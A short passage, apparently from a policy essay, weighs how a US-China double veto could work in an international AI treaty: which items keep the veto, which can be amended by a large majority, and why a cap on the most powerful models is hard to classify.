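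The size of the concession depends on how much the veto covers. The Intelsat-based proposal, a coalition of the United States and its allies, avoids the problem by leaving China out. A treaty that included both countries could keep the double veto for its main text, such as the right to inspect and the voting rules, and let a large majority change test methods and reporting rules unless both countries objected. Either country could then be outvoted on technical matters, but only if the other did not object. The cap would be the hardest item to classify, because it looks like a technical number but determines who may build the most powerful models.
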